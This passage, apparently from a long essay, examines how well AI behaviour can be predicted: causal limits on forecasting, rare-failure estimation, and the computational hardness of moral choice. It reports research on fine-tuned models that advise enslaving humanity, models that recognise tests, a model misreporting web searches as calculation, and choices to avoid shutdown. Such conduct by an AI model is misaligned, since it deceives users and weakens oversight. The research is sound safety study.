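To rule out treatment 0, the observer compares 0.4 for treatment 1 with 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, and the first figure falls short by 0.4. To rule out treatment 1, she compares 0.2 for treatment 0 with 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for treatment 1, and the first figure falls short by 0.8. So the system might rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 worse than treatment 0 to 0.8 better. Before seeing any data, she knew only that the difference lay between −1 and 1, so the record narrows the range but rules out neither treatment.

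In many cases the system also knows some facts c about the case before it acts, and utility may take any value Y from 0 to 1. The full condition, in which E_a(Y given c, z) is the average utility of action a in training cases with c and z, is then

E_a(Y given c, z) × P_a(c, z) / [P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)] − [E_b(Y given c, z) × P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] / [P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0

The denominators allow for the chance that fixing z also changes which cases have the facts c. Bellot and colleagues prove that the system is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of actions meets this condition. If no pair does, then for any two actions there are two world models that fit the whole record but rank the actions in opposite orders. No analysis of the same record can determine which ranking is correct without a further assumption.

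The result depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. Among patients with blood pressure at L, treatment 1 worked every time and treatment 0 half the time. If those success rates stayed the same and a share p of the training patients had been at L, the left side of the test for ruling out treatment 0 would be p − (0.5p + 1 − p), or 1.5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Even if treatment 0 had never worked at L, p would have to be above a half, so a hospital can rule out a treatment in this way only if most of the training patients were already in the new condition.

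Knowing more about the world model also helps. Suppose the observer knew that it contained no hidden factor affecting both blood pressure and recovery. She could then use patients who happened to be at L to judge how patients brought to L by the drug would recover, and confidently predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that no such factor remains after accounting for another recorded variable, also narrows the range. Grounding the system in several environments, such as hospitals that each controlled different variables, can narrow it too. The most direct remedy is to train or test the system on some patients who take the second drug.

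The table shows how the limits change when the observer knows less. Each figure is the smallest advantage that the system could assign to one treatment over the other, given what she knows. A figure above zero would let her rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at L | −0.4 | −0.8 |
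| Same, but the world model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy that registers at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The causes of blood pressure have changed in an unknown way, and 90 per cent of new patients are at L | −0.55 | −1 |
| The causes of blood pressure have changed in an unknown way, and nothing else | −1 | −1 |

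The fourth row describes a move from young patients to older ones, and its limits apply to patients at L. These limits are cautious, so the system could be more predictable than they suggest. The last row is a separate theorem. If a system learns that something about a variable has changed, but nobody knows how, no record of its past behaviour can rule anything out. A company that releases a language model to the public is often in a situation closer to this row than to the first, because it can't list in advance how users' requests will differ from the training data.

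### Harm and fairness in the system's own estimate

A system that is good on average can still be bad for particular people, so an observer might want to know how much harm the system predicts it will do. Under Bellot and colleagues' counterfactual definition, treatment 1 harms a patient if she would have been better off with treatment 0. The expected harm is the share of patients who would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1. No record can show this share directly, because each patient gets only one of the treatments.

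The record does set limits on the expected harm. In training, 40 per cent of patients recover with treatment 0 and 40 per cent fail to recover with treatment 1. These might be the same people or entirely different people, so the expected harm lies between 0 and 0.4. Splitting the patients by blood pressure lowers the upper limit. Everyone at L recovers with treatment 1, so it harms none of them. The other patients who recover with treatment 0 make up only 20 per cent of all patients, so the harm is at most 0.2. The paper's introduction describes perceived harm as impossible to infer from behaviour, but its own theorem is more encouraging.

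Fairness is harder to judge from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition under which a decision is fair to somebody if the system would expect the same utility for her had she belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose that patients in one group recover 70 per cent of the time. Had the same patients belonged to the other group, their chance of recovery in the system's world model could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the fairness gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3. Whatever the data, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so nobody can show from behaviour alone that a system is unfair in this sense, or that it is close to fair.

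Other definitions of fairness are easier to test from past behaviour. If fairness means that changing the group while holding every other variable fixed makes no difference to the output, a record of behaviour does narrow the range of possible results in new conditions. This gives an auditor checking a system from outside a practical reason to prefer that definition, whatever its moral merits.

### Narrow training with broad effects

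In the medical example, the system stays the same while its surroundings change. Developers of language models often change the system too, by fine-tuning it (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). They then assume that its behaviour outside the new task will stay much the same.

In a January 2026 paper in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how badly that assumption can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia. The team then asked both models selected questions unrelated to the task. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity,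 and it gave violent advice in response to some other questions, Nature Asia also reports. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba Cloud.

A forecast based on the original model's record would have put the fine-tuned model's share of misaligned answers at zero. Tests of the fine-tuned model's coding would have revealed the insecure code but not the advice. AI safety experts seem to have been surprised too. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a second-hand account, describes a preregistered survey in which they failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects.

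Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Reading the training data may not reveal the problem. For *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and found that training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

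One explanation is that the training data fit more than one rule, as with the bracket networks. Examples of insecure code fit the narrow rule "write bad code" and also a broad one, roughly "behave like someone who means harm". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the broad rule inside four open-weight models. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that fine-tuning strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters that ignore safety rules, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Strengthening one feature from the first group in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and weakening one in misaligned models brought their behaviour almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that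 matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the models learned the characters from ordinary human writing before fine-tuning.

This doesn't explain why training would produce the broad rule when the narrow one also fits the examples. Intelligibberish reports that the broad solution fits the training data better and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the training schedule, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

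Models can also recognise tests, as the experiments with the Jacobian lens suggested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe of the activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models it examined. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

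### Are real models more regular than the theorem allows?

The theorem counts every world model that fits the record as possible, however odd. Model B is rather odd, since it implies that the second drug makes treatment 0 work for everyone for whom that treatment had failed at other blood pressures, and stops treatment 1 from working for type 2. A critic can fairly reply that training doesn't pick world models at random, and that real systems carry over patterns of behaviour from one situation to the next.

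Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to pursue many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices. More capable agents must have more accurate models. If a system's world model is accurate about the new condition, an observer can predict its choice by finding out which action is best there. For the medical system, that means finding out how patients on the second drug respond to each treatment. But the proof concerns an agent's model of an environment in which it can already achieve its goals, and the medical system had never encountered the new condition.

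Experiments also show that patterns in past behaviour often carry over to new conditions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that observes an agent and writes a short program to imitate it. In a new environment, these programs predicted people's behaviour less accurately than in the original one, but more accurately than rival methods did. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a network to forecast how OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, would respond to altered or repeated questions. On a kind of question left out of its training, the network still forecast better than two much larger models that had not been trained for the task.

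Even emergent misalignment is regular in some ways. It has appeared in several models after several kinds of bad training, and Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations from before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterwards. Researchers have therefore begun to forecast such changes before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the task, concludes that many failures can be predicted from the training data, but that the forecasts aren't yet reliable enough for choosing which data to use.

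The forecasts are still rough. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a method that, before training, feeds a summary of the training data into the model's activations. For one hidden change in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted that the behaviour would appear 23.2 per cent of the time, but after training it appeared 63.4 per cent of the time. Simpler checks predicted nothing, so the method would have helped a developer decide whether to look more closely, but using 23.2 per cent in an expected-utility calculation would have been badly misleading. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model in one tendency would shift its others. It got the direction right 64 per cent of the time, and its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.21 to 0.35. Models that forecast their own changes got the direction right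 60 per cent of the time.

The reply shows that the theorem doesn't make forecasting hopeless, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. An observer who thinks model A is four times as likely as model B can assign probability 0.8 to the medical system choosing treatment 1, and use that as P(a given m). But the 0.8 comes entirely from her view of which world models training tends to produce. More training cases wouldn't change it, because any training record is equally likely under both models. To improve the estimate, she has to study similar systems, look inside this one or test it in the new condition.

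Real systems may also be less predictable than the theorem allows. Bellot and colleagues assume a consistent world model, an unlimited record, and a world in which no effect feeds back into its own causes. They also leave out systems that follow rules regardless of expected utility. A hospital has a few thousand cases at most, and its system's advice may change which patients come next.

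## Estimating rare harmful outputs before deployment

A model can pass all its tests and still do a lot of harm once many people use it, even if the tests matched real use exactly. If a model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss the problem is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 per cent. In a million uses, the same model would produce about 100 harmful outputs.

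### What clean tests can rule out

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches about 3. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For a thousand tests the limit is 0.3 per cent, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. The network in the shared-house example was worth using only if it failed less than about once in 210 runs, and establishing that with the same confidence would take about 630 runs without a failure.

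The limit is higher if testers might overlook a failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real use for new kinds of misbehaviour by an OpenAI model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The 3/n rule would give a limit of about one in 230,000. But they assumed that their automated audit was sure to detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the limit to 0.00286 per cent, or one in 35,000.

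Widely used language models answer billions of queries a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, so developers need a way to extrapolate from fewer tests.

### Learning from queries that did not fail

A typical test samples one output for each query and marks it as a pass or a fail. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 99 safe answers and then a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures the elicitation probability p_i of each query i, which is the probability that an output for that query shows the behaviour of interest. Two queries can both pass a typical test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a trillion. The highest elicitation probabilities in a small test are evidence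 of how high they will go in a larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the largest p_i among them.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a p_i above some threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

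The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is tiny. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.0001 probability of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output is about 63 per cent.

To extrapolate, they first turn each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and compare each with the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, implies that the top end of many distributions comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship is close to a straight line:

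log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. They find a and b by least squares, extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, and read off the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Inverting the first formula gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), which converts this score into a forecast of the worst-query risk. To forecast the aggregate risk, the method simulates n queries, taking the highest elicitation probabilities from the fitted line and the rest from the test.

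The table shows a simplified example with a line through just two points. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The score therefore rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
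| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |

The forecast is that one of 100,000 queries will elicit the behaviour about once in 50 tries, although no query in this test came close to eliciting it regularly. This forecast assumes a straight line, which Jones and colleagues support partly by analogy with how regularly language models' prediction errors fall as training increases. They warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds.

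### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned requests for dangerous information on 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The team split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment, then used the test sets to forecast the risk from the worst query in the larger sets. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

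For comparison, the team used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores rather than concentrating on the highest. The table gives each method's average error in base-10 log units, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
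| Aggregate risk, from tests of 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method also underestimated the worst-query risk, the more dangerous kind of mistake, less often than the log-normal method did (34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent). Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the straight-line method's average error by 0.68 log units, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

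The method's forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 log units, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 log units on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the largest errors probably concern minute probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02.

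The probabilities were so small partly because the team mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. A model can reveal the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average error of only 0.17 log units, and in 75 per cent of cases they were right about whether at least one query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

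Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.06 log units, or 0.19 where no instructions in the test had produced the misaligned choice. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

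### Making rare outputs common enough to count

Sampling a model's answers to a query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but a test with fewer samples can miss many harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

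Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They steer a copy of the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering. If p(x) is the probability of an output x from the original model and q(x) its probability from the copy, the estimate is

average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x), over outputs x sampled from the copy

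where h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that 100 of 500 outputs from the copy are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would probably have seen no harmful output at all.

The estimates broadly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the technique requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single replies from small models that don't reason at length before answering. It also relies on another language model to judge which outputs are harmful, and that judge's mistakes matter more as the true rate falls. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimate will be about eleven in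 10,000.

Small changes in wording had large effects. The team had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but sampling did confirm that wording matters. With 100 tries per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11 per cent with the original wording to 61 per cent with the most harmful rewording.

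A single query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from similar ones, but a large collection can be more reliable. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was easier than Jones and colleagues' task because the remaining requests were only about twice as numerous as those used for the prediction, and the two groups contained rewordings of many of the same requests.

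*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The method calculates one small probability as the product of several larger ones. A tester might find the most extreme tenth of responses, generate more prompts like those that produced them, and repeat. If she does this three times and 20 per cent of the last batch passes the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or two in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the team estimated the probability of extremely long responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models.

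Eshra and colleagues used prompts made of randomly generated tokens, and their estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts. They say the figures are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

To estimate how often a model will give bad replies in real use, a developer needs queries like those real users send. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is the forecast. Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

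OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, but before any member had looked at the observed rates. The paper reports that the forecasts for several GPT-5 models had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

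The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half. OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations chosen for having caused trouble before, were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better where rates changed a lot and worse where rates hardly changed.

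The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how the tools worked. They calculate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

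These comparisons cover only failures that are common enough to be counted. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Jones and colleagues' method is meant for failures this rare, but they checked it on sets of at most 500,000 queries, so its accuracy over billions is unknown.

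### How a small probability changes the decision

The more harmful a failure is, the rarer it can be and still make a model's expected utility negative. Suppose that each ordinary use of a model has a utility of 1 and each harmful output has a utility of −1,000,000. If the failure rate is one in ten million, the expected utility per use is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. At one in a million it is about zero, and at one in 100,000 it is about −9. A developer would need about three million tests with no harmful outputs to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

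With these numbers, an error of a factor of ten can turn a good decision into a bad one. But a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is still useful if the predicted rate is far from the break-even point. With a forecast of one in a billion, the developer could go ahead even if the true rate were 100 times higher.

The calculation should also include the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose the forecast is one in ten million, but the true rate is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of these two rates is about five in ten million, so the expected utility per use is about 0.5 instead of 0.9. Even a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is 3,000 times the forecast would lower the expected utility to about −14. The developer should therefore use the probability-weighted average of the plausible rates, which a few high rates can dominate, rather than the single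 most likely rate.

If every failure does separate harm, the quantity to estimate is the expected number of failures. If the first failure does nearly all the harm, for instance by making dangerous information public, it is the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, a million uses give one expected failure but a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

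### When users or conditions change

All these estimates assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

A change in the queries users send could quickly spoil a forecast. Suppose that one query in 100,000 has a 2 per cent chance of eliciting a harmful output, and that the others have none. The overall rate is two in ten million. If somebody publishes that query and it grows to 1 per cent of all traffic, the rate rises a thousandfold, to two in 10,000, although the model has not changed. One determined user could also send the query 100 times, which gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one harmful output. For this kind of misuse, the worst-query risk is more informative than the average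 rate.

Ordinary users change their habits too. OpenAI notes that old conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, especially after a new tool, a major product change or an event in the news. Changes in the conversations caused only modest errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, but each model they studied replaced a fairly similar one.

Developers can also search directly for prompts that cause harm, to find failures that ordinary traffic seldom triggers. This search may find a failure too rare to occur in practice or miss one that users will find, and it doesn't give a probability to use in the expected-utility sum. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as the queries change. That could warn a developer that the risk is rising before the first harmful output appears, if the change is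 gradual enough to notice in time.

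## Working out what an action will cause in the world

Even if we know which action a the machine will take, the action's expected utility, Σ P(o given a) × U(o), depends on how likely it is to cause each outcome o. A machine that understood the world perfectly could still face more possible plans than it has time to compare, and no real machine understands the world that well. Some effects may also arrive centuries later or result from people's reactions to the action.

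### Choosing among combinations

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke begins with an easier problem than any real machine faces. His machine can query an oracle that instantly gives the value of everything an action would cause. Finding the best of n actions takes one query per action, so the time needed grows in proportion to n (linear time). If the machine has to query separately for several kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the number of queries is n times the number of kinds.

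The work grows faster if the machine can perform more than one action, because actions can have different effects together than they do separately. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 out of 10 but score −10 together. The machine therefore has to evaluate combinations as well as single actions. With n actions, there are n(n + 1)/2 ways to do one or two of them, or 465 for 30 actions. If the order matters, there are n², or 900. Checking them all takes quadratic time, which a computer can still easily manage.

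If the machine can do any number of n actions, there are 2^n − 1 sets to compare. Thirty actions give 1,073,741,823 sets, which would take about 34 years to check at one a second. There are many more options if the order of the actions matters. Ten actions form 1,023 sets, but there are 9,864,100 ways to choose one or more of them and put them in order.

A faster computer only postpones the problem, because every extra action doubles the time. At a billion sets a second, the machine would need about one second for 30 actions, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. (Stenseke's preprint mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60 actions.)

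### Tracing causes through a network

Without an oracle, the machine has to work out the probability of each outcome itself. It can do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable in the network has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Stenseke describes a network with eight yes-or-no variables for a railway station where a trolley might run out of control. The variables include whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed, whether somebody pulls a lever, and whether the trolley is heading for five people or one.

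Eight such variables have 256 possible combinations, so a complete list would need 255 separate probabilities. The network needs only 22, because no variable has more than three direct causes. The probability of any full combination is then a product:

P(x1, x2, …, x8) = P(x1 given its causes) × P(x2 given its causes) × … × P(x8 given its causes)

To find the chance that, on a public holiday, the trolley is heading for the five people, the machine must add up these products over every combination of the variables it doesn't know. How much work that takes depends on the network's shape. If the variables form a chain, in which each one affects only the next, the machine can sum over them one at a time. A chain of 100 yes-or-no variables then takes a few hundred steps, although it has 2^100 combinations. A network with many criss-crossing arrows may have no such shortcut.

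Finding exact probabilities is NP-hard when the network can have any shape. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. These include many timetabling and packing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

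Estimating the probabilities to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard too, except in some cases, for instance when the network's structure is close to a tree or when it contains no probabilities close to zero. The second exception is of limited use for predicting rare disasters, because their probabilities are close to zero.

### Planning without seeing everything

Stenseke also considers machines that make a series of decisions while seeing only part of the situation. Such a machine assigns a probability to each state the world might be in and updates these probabilities after every observation. Its plan has to cover every series of observations it might make. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step plan involves 31 choices, so there are 2^31 possible plans, or about two billion. With six steps, there are 63 choices and about nine billion billion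 possible plans.

Sometimes the world also changes while nobody is watching. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The manager learns about a child's mood only while somebody is attending to that child, and the others may misbehave in the meantime. This is a restless bandit problem. In the worst case, it is very hard even to tell whether the best strategy achieves anything at all, so no fast method can guarantee a good approximation.

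The table gives the main results. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists believe they are harder than problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

| Problem | Difficulty | What the result assumes |
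| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single action | n questions | An oracle gives the value of each action |
| Best one or two actions | n(n + 1)/2 questions, or n² if order matters | An oracle gives the value of each combination |
| Best set of any size | 2^n − 1 questions | Same, and the value of a set can't be worked out from its parts |
| Exact probabilities in a causal network | NP-hard | The machine knows the whole network, which can have any shape |
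| Approximate probabilities in a causal network | NP-hard | Same, with a guaranteed limit on the error |
| Best plan with partial observation and a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | The machine knows how likely each action is to lead to each state |
| Same, with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable | Same |

All these results leave out the work of learning how the world behaves. A machine that learns by trial and error may have to cause some kinds of harm before it can predict them.

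### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He is almost certainly right if a perfect machine must find the best action in every problem, whatever its size and shape, in a reasonable time. But the results don't show that a machine will fail at any particular problem. For example, a computer with a fast enough oracle could pick the best set of 30 actions in about a second.

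Real problems may also be easier than the worst case. Suppose that the 30 actions fall into six groups of five, and that actions affect one another only within a group. The machine can then find the best choice in each group separately, which takes 6 × 31 = 186 questions instead of over a billion. Stenseke accepts that we can't tell from worst cases alone how well a method will work, and he mentions the success of reinforcement learning in games such as Go. But games have simple positions and clear rewards. In other settings the designers have to assume a simple structure, and the machine will make mistakes if the assumption is wrong. For example, if the tomatoes were in one group and the pineapple in another, the machine would ignore how they affect each other and put both in the salad.

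A consequentialist might also accept an approximation, since little is lost by choosing an action that does 99 per cent as much good as the best one. Stenseke replies that many of these problems are hard even to approximate. But those results are about methods that guarantee a limit on the error, and a machine can find good plans without such a guarantee. To decide whether to use the machine, people need to know whether its plans are better than what would happen without it, not how far they fall short of the best possible.

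People face the same limits if their minds work by computation, which Stenseke leaves open. He proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should demand only calculations that its followers can carry out. Some consequentialists therefore recommend simple rules that usually lead to good results. The limits weaken Anderson and colleagues' argument for machines, that a program can go through all the possible actions, because no program can check every combination of more than a few dozen actions. They still give no reason to trust people over machines.

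### Effects too remote to foresee

Predicting an action's effects takes a great deal of calculation, and the philosopher James Lenman argues that people also lack nearly all the information the calculation needs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Some actions affect which people will exist. Killing someone or having a child does so directly, and a great many apparently trivial actions do so indirectly. Such actions plausibly have massive effects that nobody can trace. The effects people can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total, so nobody can use a theory that judges actions by all their effects to decide what to do.

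In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves shows how a small act can change who is born. Suppose somebody walking home stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, which slightly delays or speeds up many other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly an effect of helping the old lady.

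G. E. Moore suggested, and J. J. C. Smart later maintained, that the effects of an action fade with time like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this, because the number of people whose identity depends on the action grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Many will cancel, but the total will typically still be around 100 in one direction or the other. The action will do more harm than good about 49.6 per cent of the time. So people can have almost no idea which of two actions will have the better consequences.

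A machine that maximises expected utility doesn't need to know an action's unforeseeable effects. If the foreseeable effects of helping an old lady have an expected value of 1, and each unforeseeable effect has an expected value of zero, the expected value of helping her is still 1. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories have the same probability, they cancel out when the machine compares the two actions.

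Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour one over another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know is that somebody will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, you could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours.

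Greaves replies that this only rules out the unrestricted principle. People rightly use some version of it for a coin they know nothing about, and researchers use one to interpret medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues instead that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning of any kind would be impossible without it. If so, Lenman's objection applies to every theory on which people should consider consequences.

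*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, makes a different reply. It points out that even if nobody could predict an effect, it would still matter whether the effect was good or bad. This defends consequentialism as a standard of rightness, but it doesn't help a machine choose what to do.

There may be no fact about what an untaken action would have caused. Greaves assumes determinism, so that each precisely described action leads to exactly one future. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that talk of "the" consequences of an action either makes no sense or requires a startling assumption about what would have happened otherwise. He is arguing against the view that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.

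### When the evidence points both ways

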